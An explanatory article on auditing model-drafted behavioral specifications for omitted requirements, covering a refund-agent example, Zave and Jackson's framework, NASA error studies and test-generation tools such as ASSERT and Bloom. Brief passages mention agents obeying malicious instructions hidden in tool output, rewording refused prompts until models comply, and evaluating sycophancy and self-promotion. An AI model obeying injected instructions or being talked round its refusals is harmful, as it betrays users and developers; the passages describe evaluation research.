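# Auditing AI-drafted behavioral specifications for missing requirements

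## Behavioral specifications and missing requirements

A behavioral specification is a written set of rules for what a system should and should not do. Software engineers have written them for decades, and AI developers now write them for language models and for agents (programs in which a model takes actions such as sending payments). People read a specification to learn what to expect from the system, and testers derive tests from it. A language model now often writes the first draft. If that draft omits a requirement, the tests derived from it won't check for that requirement, so the system can pass every test and still violate it.

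Specialists disagree about what counts as a specification. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar where some participants used the word for a document that describes expected behavior, while others applied it to nearly everything produced in software work, including code. An audit needs the narrower meaning, because if the code is its own specification, the system is correct by definition and there is nothing to compare it with. The report also notes that specifications written by language models are not guaranteed to be correct.

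### From rules to tests

One public example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains a fairly small set of hard rules that no user or developer can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. A hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, whereas the policy against abuse is a default, so the model can roast a user who asks for it. Many rules come with short worked cases. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. An answer that provides the plan complies with the rule, and an answer that first makes the user justify the business ethically violates it.

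Product policies are usually narrower. A shop's policy for its support agent might cover who gets a refund, the maximum amount, and when a human takes over. A rubric is narrower still, listing criteria for scoring one answer or task. The Model Spec's guidance on side effects resembles a rubric. It lists considerations for an agent to balance: minimizing irreversible actions, acting in proportion to the goal, avoiding bad surprises, and preferring steps that someone can undo. OpenAI offers the list to help a model choose what to do, but a grader could turn each item into a criterion and score a record of the agent's work against it.

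To test a rule, a tester picks a situation it applies to and works out the expected result. The tobacco case already supplies most of a test. The tester sends the request and checks that the answer is a business plan and not a lecture. OpenAI has published a suite of such tests, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of representative scenarios to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible. A tester can work out the expected result only if the rule is definite. OpenAI wants each rule to be definite enough that one reader can write an answer and another can tell whether it follows the rule.

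All of this starts from a rule in the specification. If the specification has no rule for a situation, the tester has nothing to start from. Even a tester who thinks of the situation has to get the expected result from somewhere else.

### A refund agent with five rules

The following case is invented. An online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests, and a language model drafts five rules for it:

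1. If the agent has verified the order, the return is within 30 days and the amount is at most $100, it pays the refund.
2. If the same holds but the amount is over $100, it passes the request to a human.
3. If it has not verified the order, it asks for the order number and pays nothing.
4. It never discloses another customer's data.
5. It states the amount before paying.

A tester writes four tests for each rule. One test of the first rule might be a verified order for $40 returned on day 12, with an expected refund of $40. Another might use the limits, $100 on day 30. A test of the second rule might use $100.01. The agent passes all twenty tests.

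The shop needs four more things from its agent that the draft leaves out. First, the agent needs a rule for late returns. If a customer sends back a $60 jacket on day 45, the agent has no rule for whether to pay, refuse or call a human. Second, it must avoid paying twice when the payment tool times out. The money may have gone out even though no reply arrived in time, so an agent that simply tries again could pay twice. Third, it must prevent customers from getting round the $100 limit by splitting a claim. Otherwise, someone who returns $240 worth of goods in three claims of $80 gets the full amount without human review. Fourth, it must not pay someone who has taken over another person's account, even if they supply a valid order number, which they can find in the order history.

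### Omission, ambiguity, contradiction and discretion

A requirement is one thing the system must do or must not do, whether or not anyone has written it down. An omission is a requirement missing from the draft. The refund agent has nine requirements, five written and four omitted. Omissions are hard to find by reading the draft alone because identifying them requires knowing what the shop needs.

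Other faults are visible in the text. An ambiguous rule, for example, is present but can be read in more than one way. The slides *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* give the example "The system shall be safe", which doesn't specify how safe, or safe in what way. Rule 1 of the refund draft has a smaller ambiguity, since the 30 days could run from purchase or from delivery. The slides treat incomplete requirements separately, with the example "the system shall do X", which omits when, how often and how fast. Their example of a missing requirement is what the system shall do if it *can't* do X. The line between incomplete and missing requirements is not sharp, and readers will disagree about whether the payment timeout is a missing condition on rule 1 or a missing rule. This matters little for an audit, because either way the draft lacks behavior the shop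 needs.

In a contradiction, two rules require incompatible things. *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy*, from a NASA research project on verification, puts inconsistency in a separate category from ambiguity and divides it into internal and external conflicts. The refund draft may contain an internal conflict. If a customer returns a gift, rule 5 requires the agent to state the amount the giver paid, which rule 4 arguably protects as another customer's data. OpenAI resolves a conflict between two Model Spec rules, on not lying and on being warm, by stating in the text that the model should be polite but avoid white lies that amount to sycophancy.

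A specification can also leave something out on purpose. The refund draft has no rule for how the agent words an apology, and the shop may well be content with any civil wording. Much of the Model Spec leaves this kind of room. Users and developers can override its defaults, its decision lists leave the weighing to the model, and OpenAI does not expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters about a model's behavior. It compares the document to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to fill it out.

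When a draft doesn't specify a behavior, the text alone doesn't show whether the gap is an omission or deliberate discretion. An auditor has to find out whether the people responsible for the system would accept every behavior the gap permits. For example, a draft might not say what the agent should do when a customer returns a jacket on day 45. The draft has an omission if the shop would be angry to learn that the agent refunds some late customers and refuses others. If the shop is happy for the agent to use its judgment, nothing is missing, though a sentence recording that decision would save the next auditor from having to find out again.

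### Complete relative to what?

A specification is complete only relative to some standard, and two standards are in common use.

Internal completeness means that every case the draft's own terms allow has a rule. The first three refund rules use three terms: whether the agent has verified the order, whether the return is within 30 days, and whether the amount is over $100. Each has two values, so there are eight combinations. Rule 3 covers the four in which the agent has not verified the order, and Rules 1 and 2 cover one each. No rule covers the remaining two, which are verified late returns of $100 or less and verified late returns of more than $100. Someone who knows nothing about shops could therefore find the missing late-return rule by checking each combination, which is the idea behind condition tables.

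External completeness means that the draft covers what people need and what the world can do. The other three omissions are failures of external completeness. Listing combinations will not reveal them, because the draft has no term for a timeout, a set of related claims, or the person at the keyboard. Split claims are especially awkward because each $80 claim falls under rule 1 and the agent does exactly what the rule requires, but the result is still wrong. The same problem arises with the account thief.

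Some aids fall between the two standards. A checklist by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, begins with whether the specification covers the response to out-of-range values for every input. The next item is whether it covers the case in which an expected input never arrives, including how long to wait. An auditor who applied this second item to the payment tool's confirmation would find the missing timeout requirement. This requires no knowledge of refunds, since replies can fail to arrive in many kinds of systems, but someone must already have noticed that the confirmation is an input.

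### Zave and Jackson's account

In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out what external completeness means. Zave summarizes the paper's message as saying that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer system that someone will build and connect to it. Zave and Jackson sort statements by grammatical mood. An indicative statement describes the environment as it is, with or without the machine. An optative statement describes it as people would like it to be because of the machine. Three kinds of statement follow, in the wording of the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which condenses the paper's definitions:

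- A requirement (*R*) is an optative property that expresses what the customer wants from the project.
- Domain knowledge (*K*) consists of indicative properties relevant to the project. The paper's other name for it is domain assumptions, a useful reminder that it can be false.
- A specification (*S*) is an optative property that engineers can implement directly and that supports satisfaction of the requirements.

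The three stand in this relation:

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means "entail", so if the domain knowledge is true and the machine meets its specification, the requirements must hold. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) presents this entailment as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

In the payment timeout example, the requirement *R* is that the shop pays each valid refund exactly once. The specification *S* is that the agent sends payment requests until it receives a confirmation, which is a natural way to carry out rule 1. Deriving *R* from *S* also requires an assumption *K* about the environment, that a confirmation arrives if and only if money has moved. If *K* holds, only the last request moves money, so the refund is paid once and *R* follows. But a payment service can send the money and lose the reply. Then *K* is false and the proof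 fails, even though the agent has met its specification. The shop can repair *S* by having the agent look up the first payment before it sends a second. Or it can change the environment so that a suitable *K* becomes true, for example by using a payment service that ignores duplicate requests.

Account takeover illustrates another part of the framework, Zave and Jackson's distinction between actions in which the machine participates and actions in which it does not. The shop's requirement is about who receives the money. The agent takes part in the login and the chat but not in the theft of a password, so "do not pay thieves" is a valid requirement but can't serve as the agent's specification. To turn it into one, an engineer needs domain knowledge, such as the fact that thieves tend to change the payout account shortly before they claim. The specification can then require the agent to stop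 and call a human when it sees a recent change to that account. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, also finds that checking requirements for completeness depends heavily on knowing the domain's constraints, limitations and risks.

The formula can show only that a specification is enough to meet a given *R*, which limits its use in audits. If nobody has put account takeover into *R*, then *K* and *S* can entail every requirement in *R* while the thief still collects the refund. Only people who know the business, or evidence from the world, can show that the stated requirements are enough.

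### Missing requirements on Voyager and Galileo

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) provides evidence on how common such gaps are in careful engineering. Lutz studied errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft. She counted 87 safety-related software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, where "safety-related" meant that the effects could be significant or catastrophic. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the development process.

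In roughly half of the faults, the software had the function but got it wrong (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo). In another group, a necessary operation was missing, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Apart from faults at the interfaces between components, most faults came from a failure to recognize or understand the requirements. A 2017 summary of the paper reports that missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognizing requirements, which are a subset of the 209 errors. That is still a lot for teams with NASA's resources, and it probably understates the problem, since the count could not include omissions that testing did not expose.

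In the later paper *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski reviewed problem reports from testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers before their 2003 launch. Of 160 reports that led to a change in the flight software, 35 involved missing or incomplete requirements. So did 11 of the 44 most critical reports they reviewed from seven spacecraft already in operation. The two shares, 22% and 25%, are not directly comparable because the flight figure covers only critical problems. Four of the 11 flight problems came from failed or worn hardware, such as a damaged solar array that would not deploy correctly. The other seven came from unusual events, including a burst of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft and made it hard to work out its position. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the environment did something that the engineers' *K* had not allowed for.

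### Counting what a draft covers

To measure how much a draft leaves out, an auditor needs a reference list, a list of requirements against which to score the draft. Experts usually write it. The draft's recall is then

recall = (requirements on the reference list that the draft covers) / (all requirements on the reference list)

For the refund agent, with all nine requirements on the list, recall is 5/9, or 56%. The tester would have reported rule coverage, the share of the draft's rules that have at least one test, which is 5/5, or 100%. Requirement coverage, the share of requirements that have at least one test, is also 5/9, because every test came from a rule. Adding more tests for the same five rules would not raise it.

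Precision is the share of the proposed requirements that match something on the reference list. The refund draft has 100% precision because the shop wants all five of its rules. A drafter that proposes only obvious requirements will tend to get high precision and low recall, and a reader who checks each rule and finds nothing wrong has checked only precision.

Recall is only as reliable as the reference list. If the shop's experts had also forgotten account takeover, the list would have eight entries and the same draft would score 5/8, or 63%. The score also depends on how finely the experts divide the entries. If they split late returns into "a few days late" and "months late", the same draft would drop to 5/10. Someone must also decide whether a loosely worded rule covers an entry on the list. Recall gives every entry the same weight, so a missing rule about jackets returned late lowers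 it as much as a missing rule about stolen accounts.

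## From a model's draft to a test suite

Software can now turn a short description into a scored test suite. Microsoft released one such open-source tool, ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), in June 2026. As Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains, a developer describes the intended behavior in plain language. Language models then expand the description into rules, write test cases for the rules and grade the system's performance on them. Each stage works from the previous stage's output, so we can trace a single omission through the pipeline and see who could still catch it.

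### One omission in a travel planner

The ASSERT project site gives the example of a travel-planning agent with tools for searching flights and hotels, checking the weather and travel advisories, and validating a budget. The developer's description names six possible failures: using the wrong tools, ignoring the budget, inventing details such as flight numbers, stereotyping travelers or destinations, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and agreeing with a bad itinerary. Suppose the travel company also needs the agent to warn customers who require a visa, which is not part of Microsoft's example. The description doesn't mention visas, so the draft starts out missing this requirement.

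In the first stage, which Microsoft calls systematization, a model turns the description into a concept specification, a structured document that lists the forms the behavior can take, with definitions and edge cases. This stage is the best chance of recovering the visa rule without human help, because the travel example lets the model search the web, and a page of advice on foreign trips could well mention visas. But the configuration specifies six behavior categories and the description already lists six failures, so there may be no room for a seventh.

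A model then converts the concept specification into a taxonomy, a list of behaviors marked as allowed or not allowed. The project site shows one allowed behavior, planning a valid itinerary within the budget, and five forbidden ones. Stereotyping is not among the five, although it appears in the description. The site may show a shortened list, but if the list is complete, a requirement that the developer wrote down has already been lost.

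Developers and policy experts can edit the taxonomy before the next stage, according to ASSERT's documentation. A reviewer who compares the taxonomy with the description will notice that stereotyping is missing. Neither text mentions visas, so the reviewer will add that rule only if they think of it themselves.

Next, a model writes the test cases. These are single prompts or longer conversations, and they include both ordinary requests and attempts to provoke a failure. ASSERT spreads the cases over dimensions that the developer chooses, which testers call stratification. The travel example uses the type of traveler, such as a solo backpacker or an elderly couple, and the type of trip, such as a luxury honeymoon or a business trip to several cities. Stratification tests the same rules in more situations without adding new ones, though a business trip through several countries might raise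 the visa question by accident.

Suppose a test involves a trip that requires a visa, and the agent plans it without mentioning visas. ASSERT records the agent's tool calls and intermediate steps as well as its answer, so the omission is on record. But the judge model has to decide whether the agent showed a failure "as defined in the taxonomy" and cite the rule or policy decision behind its verdict. No rule covers visas, so a judge that follows its instructions passes the trip. Microsoft advises developers to read the failures and traces, since these can show that the specification needs work, but this trip would be among the passes, which developers have less reason to read.

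The pipeline can also introduce omissions. In the most common failure, according to ASSERT's documentation, a content filter on one of the models leaves the output weak or incomplete, but the run still finishes normally. In a test of self-harm advice, for example, a filtered model might leave the worst cases out of the taxonomy, and the developer would see only a shorter list.

### What ASSERT's coverage study measured

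Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house baseline that generated tests more directly from the same written intent. The study covered five behaviors (social scoring, sycophancy, task adherence, tool-use governance and unsafe health guidance) and three target models. ASSERT's suites covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behavior space, produced about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting, and separated strong systems from weak ones more than four times as well. They also had about half as many cases where every model behaved the same way, which are useless for comparison.

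The coverage ratio is hard to interpret because Microsoft doesn't give the absolute figures. ASSERT could have covered 60% of the intended behavior against a baseline of 50%, or 96% against a baseline of 80%. Both methods are measured against the *intended* behavior, so missing a requirement that nobody had in mind would lower neither score. Microsoft similarly concludes that "coverage is largely determined upstream," so an underspecified behavior produces an underspecified set of tests.

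Two further checks had little to do with omissions. Judge models typically agreed with human annotators on 80–90% of cases, not far below the roughly 90% agreement between humans. Subject-matter experts reviewed 15 generated datasets and found them generally well aligned with the intended policy, which is evidence of precision but not of recall.

### Drafting with simulated experts

ASSERT's first stage follows a method from *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), designed to turn broad concepts such as "digital empathy" into something testers can measure. The method's concept specification consists of patterns with slots. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a target group and expresses hate toward it, where "target group" is a slot with values such as religion, disability and age. A missing value can therefore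 remove a whole family of test cases.

The method has three phases. First, a research agent searches the literature and writes a report. Second, a model selects a panel of expert personas, which other agents play. The panel for hate-based rhetoric had eleven personas, including a human-rights lawyer, a sociolinguist and a content moderator. The simulated experts propose phenomena over several rounds, and a moderator agent merges the proposals. Third, one agent drafts the specification, another scores it against a worksheet, and the first revises it.

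The second phase is the most likely to recover omissions. In the discussion of hate-based rhetoric, the simulated lawyer proposed hostility presented as constitutional or security policy. A round later, the simulated extremism analyst added stories about one population "replacing" another. A single prompt might have missed either. But OpenAI's o3 played all eleven experts, so they could all miss something o3 tends to overlook. Agarwal and colleagues say the simulated discussion is no substitute for real experts or affected communities.

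They compared this multi-agent method with a direct one, in which o3 writes the specification from a single prompt. As a reference, they translated the definitions in an earlier human-written paper on each concept into the same format. Two experts, one for each concept, each spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Attribute | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: direct | Hate: reference | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: direct | Empathy: reference |
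|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ease of turning into measurements | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Granularity | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Provenance | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Salience | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

The experts gave the completeness scores of 4 to the documents behind each specification, such as the research report and the discussion log. The direct method has no score because it produces no such documents. On the worksheet, a 4 means that the drafters considered several alternative accounts of the concept and compared them fairly well, though superficially in places. The score doesn't measure the share of requirements a specification covers, so a draft could earn a 4 and still lack an important rule. The logs ran to more than a hundred pages each, too long for the experts to examine in detail, and every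 number in the table is a single co-author's judgment.

The experts' comments are more informative about omissions than their scores. In the multi-agent draft on hate, the definition of a target group named some protected characteristics that were missing from the slot's values. The slot for supposedly inferior traits listed low intelligence, moral corruption, criminal nature and disease, but had no value for claims of physical or aesthetic inferiority. The direct draft's first pattern lists eight protected classes, its second lists six, and its third, on dehumanizing language, lists four. The third no longer includes sexual orientation, even though one of its examples dehumanizes gay people. A careful reader can catch this sort of gap by comparing parts of the draft.

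Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much one specification reveals about another. They had a model label the same texts under both specifications, then trained a classifier to predict each label of the target specification from the labels of the source. For each target label,

recoverability = 1 − (prediction loss / entropy of the label)

where entropy measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the source. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on guessing from the label's frequency. For hate-based rhetoric, the multi-agent draft recovered 0.51 of the direct draft, and the direct draft recovered only 0.39 of the multi-agent one, which suggests that the direct draft makes coarser distinctions. Both drafts came from o3, so the method of drafting changed the content a good deal. The measure can't show which draft is more complete, and a requirement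 missing from both would leave no trace in it.

### Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) describes a similar pipeline from Anthropic. A researcher supplies a description of one behavior, such as sycophancy, and can add example transcripts. One agent expands the description into a detailed account of how the behavior works, another invents scenarios that might bring it out, and a third acts out the scenarios with the target model. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. In the workflow Anthropic describes, researchers inspect sample evaluations and adjust the setup until the samples capture what they intend, which gives them a chance to notice a gap before the large runs.

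To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten odd habits, such as flattery or ascribing moral worth to inanimate objects. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behavior once someone has described it. It can't be evidence about omissions, because the researchers used the same description to create each habit and to start the test.

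The choice of model also affects which situations the suite covers. When Gupta and colleagues asked for scenarios about political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models. A team that used only one model would get a suite with that model's leanings. Gupta and colleagues recommend a different Anthropic tool, Petri, for discovering behaviors nobody has described. Petri explores a model's behavior more broadly.

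### Suites built on human-written specifications

OpenAI based its Model Spec test suite on a document that people wrote and have revised over time. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, broke the text into 225 focus areas, each a clause that matters to the model's behavior, and produced 596 prompts to test them. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and a short rubric for each one. At least one researcher then reviewed every prompt for realism and for whether it tested its clause. The team also wrote sample answers, labeled them as compliant or not, and checked that the verdicts reached with each rubric matched the labels.

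Guo and Wolfe say the suite covers only text, with no images or agentic tasks, which OpenAI measures internally with other tests. It averages fewer than three prompts per focus area, and the prompts are everyday requests with no tricks. They could be precise about these gaps because they had a list of clauses, but a rule missing from the Model Spec would not be on that list. The compliance rates they report, from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, measure adherence only to rules already in the Spec.

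Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) automated more of the work in *SpecEval*. They took 118 statements from three documents (OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and the rules for Google's Sparrow) and had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each statement, for a total of 2,360. People checked a small random sample. When models from the same developer served as judges, adherence to the developer's document was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Ahmed and colleagues counted 46 statements in the Model Spec, while Guo and Wolfe later counted 225 focus areas in a newer version. Both test suites cover every item on their lists, so full rule coverage can mean quite different amounts of testing.

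In one of their cases, a Model Spec statement on imminent harm calls for a disclaimer and generic advice, but several models gave instructions for CPR. The judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the instructions served the rule's purpose of preventing harm, and they blame its wording. If the rule needed an exception for emergencies, its absence led the tests to penalize good behavior, whereas a missing rule usually lets bad behavior through.

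Even a published claim about a model's behavior may have no test. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) identified 56 safety claims, across three areas, in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the documents in which developers report how a model behaves. Outsiders could test 29 of them by sending prompts, and an existing benchmark, SORRY-Bench, had prompts that exercised 17. The name of a benchmark category, such as self-harm, was therefore poor evidence that anyone had tested a particular claim in that area.

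Moshood and colleagues then reworded the benchmark's prompts and looked for cases where a model had refused the original but complied with the new version. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. Those 19 contradicted 6 of the 9 covered claims for which a refusal was the right test.

Testing can also make the specification worse. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should publish evidence that their models follow their specifications. He concedes that this gives a developer who expects to do badly on some behavior a reason to describe it vaguely or leave it out.

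### Measuring what the rules contribute

A capable tester might think of the missing cases anyway, and the omissions would then do little damage. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested this with small Python functions. Each task begins with a ticket, a short request in plain language that leaves out some edge cases. One ticket is for a function that keeps a number within a lower and an upper limit, but it doesn't specify what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one. A model writes the function from the ticket alone.

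A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then writes tests without seeing the code. In the main condition, it receives a hand-written list of rules, about five per task, and writes one test for each. In the baseline, it receives only the ticket and writes the same number of tests, with an instruction to include invalid inputs, error conditions and boundary values. If any tests fail, a model repairs the function. Finally, the function is checked for correctness with a hand-written test suite that no model has seen.

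On the eight core tasks, two models wrote 48 functions, of which 30 had bugs. The tester with the rules caught all 30, and the baseline caught 18. Without the instruction about edge cases, the tester caught none, and doubling its tests raised that only to 3. Haeri and Ghelichi then added a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write code and gave the baseline a second round of repairs. After repair, 100% of functions were correct with the rules and 62% without them.

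Nearly all of the benefit came from the content of the rules rather than from making the tester plan. Haeri and Ghelichi checked this by asking a tester without the rules to break the task into behaviors and write one test for each. It caught 2 of the 30 bugs. Another tester received the rules as a single paragraph, with no instruction to take them one at a time, and caught 27.

Listing a rule doesn't guarantee a useful test for it. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) defines a test as adequate for a requirement only if it exercises the required behavior and correctly checks the outcome. One of Haeri and Ghelichi's functions splits a list into chunks, and its rules require the chunk size to be at least 1. The tester tried a size of 0, which already caused an error, and so missed a bug that appeared at −1. Rule coverage would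 still have counted the rule as tested.

Haeri and Ghelichi also created omissions deliberately, by removing the rules about invalid input from the five core tasks with bugs. The number of faulty functions detected fell from 30 of 30 to 6 of 30. They call this decline graceful because the remaining tests stayed accurate and the loss matched the missing rules. In practice, a team would have no hidden suite, so it would just see the other 24 faulty functions pass every test.

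Writing more tests didn't make up for missing rules. For another six tasks, Haeri and Ghelichi took the edge cases from published standards and common conventions, such as the format of internet addresses. Eight separate baseline suites repeated the same obvious cases and together caught 15 of 29 faulty functions, no more than the first two had caught. One suite written from the rules caught all 29.

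The gain was also present with other models, at 28 points for GPT-5.3-codex and 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It appeared again when Haeri and Ghelichi used existing code as the standard of correctness. On functions from two widely used language-processing libraries, a tester with the rules caught 90% of bugs, compared with 40% for the baseline.

The evidence is narrow, however. Most tasks are single small functions, and Haeri and Ghelichi chose tickets that leave edge cases unstated. On HumanEval+, a public benchmark of well-specified problems, the advantage vanished, with 13 of 22 bugs caught using the rules and 14 without them. Code also has exact expected results, whereas conversations often need a judge model to decide whether they were acceptable. The size of the gain therefore won't carry over directly to a refund agent or a travel planner.

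### When a model writes the rules

Haeri and Ghelichi used hand-written rules, but in an appendix they had a model write them instead. They gave Sonnet 4.6 only each ticket and the function's signature (its name and inputs), and it listed as many rules as the human list had. The same model then wrote tests from those rules. In another condition, they prompted the model to prioritize errors and boundary cases when deriving the rules.

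| Rules given to the tester | Bugs caught | Correct code wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 100% | 0% |
| Model-derived, plain prompt | 47% | 0% |
| Model-derived, prompted for edge cases | 100% | 33% |
| None, but told to test edge cases | 100% | 0% |

With a plain prompt, the model's rules read well and led to accurate tests, but they mostly restated the ticket. For the function with two limits, the human list had a rule for a lower limit above the upper one, while the model's corresponding rule covered the harmless case of equal limits. For a function that reads Roman numerals, the model's five rules all described valid input. The tests caught none of the bugs in these two functions, but they caught every bug in a function that divides a list into pages.

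Prompting for edge cases recovered all the lost detection. But the model now had to fill in behavior the ticket didn't settle, and it sometimes got this wrong. For example, it specified that Roman numerals must be in capitals, so a test rejected a correct function for accepting "iv". In Zave and Jackson's terms, the model had identified a missing requirement and then filled it in with a guess at what the customer wanted. An auditor can use the model's list of edge cases as questions for the customer, but turning the list straight into tests leads to false alarms.

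With no rules, the tester caught every bug, as the last row of the table shows, so giving it the model's plain draft cut detection by more than half. This is probably because it wrote one test per rule, and the rules steered it toward normal use. However, the same model with the same instruction had caught only 18 of 30 bugs in the main experiment. Haeri and Ghelichi ran the appendix experiments through a different service, which may explain the change, but the gap shows that the baseline is unstable. The 47% is therefore better evidence about the quality of the model's rules than about whether a tester needs rules. It also gives teams a reason to have some tests written directly from the original request, since a tester who sees only the draft inherits its gaps.

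Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that to repair the model's rules, a person needed to add or correct only five across the eight tasks, whose hand-written lists had 38 in total. They could identify the five because they already had the hand-written lists and the hidden tests. An auditor who has only the draft must first find out which rules are missing.

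## What model-written criteria leave out, measured against expert ones

Haeri and Ghelichi found that tests based on a model's own rules caught only 47% of bugs, and they could tell which rules were missing because they had hand-written lists to compare with. Other researchers have made the same comparison on a larger scale, mostly with rubrics, because several benchmarks publish expert-written ones. Writing a rubric for one task is similar to writing a specification for a whole system, since in both cases a model reads a request and writes down what a good result must do.

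### Matching the two lists

The model writes its criteria without seeing the experts' list. A matcher, usually a judge model, then checks whether each expert criterion expresses the same requirement as any of the model's criteria, even if the wording differs. The matches are used to calculate recall, the share of expert criteria that the model's list covers, and precision, the share of the model's criteria that match an expert criterion.

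A model can propose hundreds of criteria, which is more than most people will review. A third measure therefore counts only the first *k* criteria on a ranked list:

recall@*k* = (expert criteria that the first *k* proposed criteria match) / (all expert criteria)

Suppose a model proposes twelve criteria for the refund agent, and the shop has nine requirements. Three of the criteria are versions of "state the amount before paying", and two are versions of "ask for the order number". Four more cover one requirement each: privacy, large refunds, late returns and payment timeouts. The remaining three, such as greeting the customer by name, match no requirement. Nine of the twelve criteria match a requirement, so precision is 75%. Together they cover six of the nine requirements, so recall is 67%.

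Suppose the shop has time to review only four criteria, and the ranking puts the repeated ones first. The shop gets three versions of the amount rule and one of the order-number rule, so recall@4 is 2/9, or 22%. A better choice of four from the same list would have covered four of the nine requirements, or 44%. The 22-point difference is the coverage-selection gap, which measures the coverage lost because of the ranking and excludes requirements the model never proposed.

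### Four due-diligence tasks

The term comes from *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), a study of legal due diligence, the checks that lawyers make before a client commits to a deal. The study used 20 tasks from Harvey LAB, a public benchmark of legal work, with 16 for developing the method and four for testing it. In one test task, a lawyer must read eight documents about a software vendor and write a memo for the procurement committee. The expert rubric for that memo has 73 criteria, one of which requires the summary to give the total contract value of $43.2 million.

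Their system searches the documents in five ways:

- A free-form process proposes criteria from the task and the documents, and runs four times.
- An obligation process goes through the contracts provision by provision.
- A cross-reference process follows each company, person or asset from one document to the next.
- A fact process starts from each stated fact and checks whether the memo should reflect it.
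- A refinement process returns to criteria already proposed and restores details such as amounts, dates and clause numbers.

After removing duplicates, the system had between 336 and 478 criteria per task. On average, these included nearly nine in ten of the experts' criteria (a recall of 0.876). When the same model wrote a rubric in a single call, recall averaged 0.782 over the three kinds of task. The larger search improved recall by 20 points on a governance review but only 1 point on the vendor memo.

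New ways of searching for criteria raised recall much more than generating extra criteria did. Adding the obligation process raised recall by 10 points, cross-referencing by 9 and the fact process by 6. When Karkehabadi and colleagues generated more criteria along the existing lines, recall rose by at most 1.5 points, and the extra criteria were mostly noise. An auditor of the refund agent could likewise go through the agent's tools one at a time, which might bring up the payment timeout, and then the people who could profit from a wrong refund, which might bring up the account thief. Asking the model ten more times for "more requirements" would probably produce more versions of the amount rule.

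Because 400 criteria are too many to review for one memo, the system ranks them. To measure how much the ranking loses, Karkehabadi and colleagues compared it with a selection that uses the experts' list. At each step, this selection adds the proposal that covers the most expert criteria not yet covered. No one could select this way in practice, but the comparison shows how well a selection from the same proposals could do.

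| Criteria kept | Recall with the system's ranking | Recall when selecting with the experts' list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 | 36.8 |
| 20 | 0.144 | 0.662 | 51.8 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 57.3 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 | 52.7 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 | 34.5 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 | 15.4 |

The 60 top-ranked criteria covered 0.349, although 60 well-chosen ones would have covered everything the whole pool did. The gap was large on all four tasks.

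Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that selection, rather than generation, is now the bottleneck. This gives too little credit to the single call, whose recall of 0.782 is higher than that of the system's top 200 criteria. They don't say how long the single-call list was, but if it was well under 200 criteria, a reviewer with limited time would have done better with it. On the two tasks where the comparison was possible, recall was 0.829 for the single call, 0.895 for the pool and 0.934 for both together, so the single call found some criteria that the large search missed.

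### Cutting a long list

The system converts each criterion in the pool into a vector that represents its meaning, then ranks it by its average similarity to the five most similar criteria. A high score means that the model proposed much the same thing several times.

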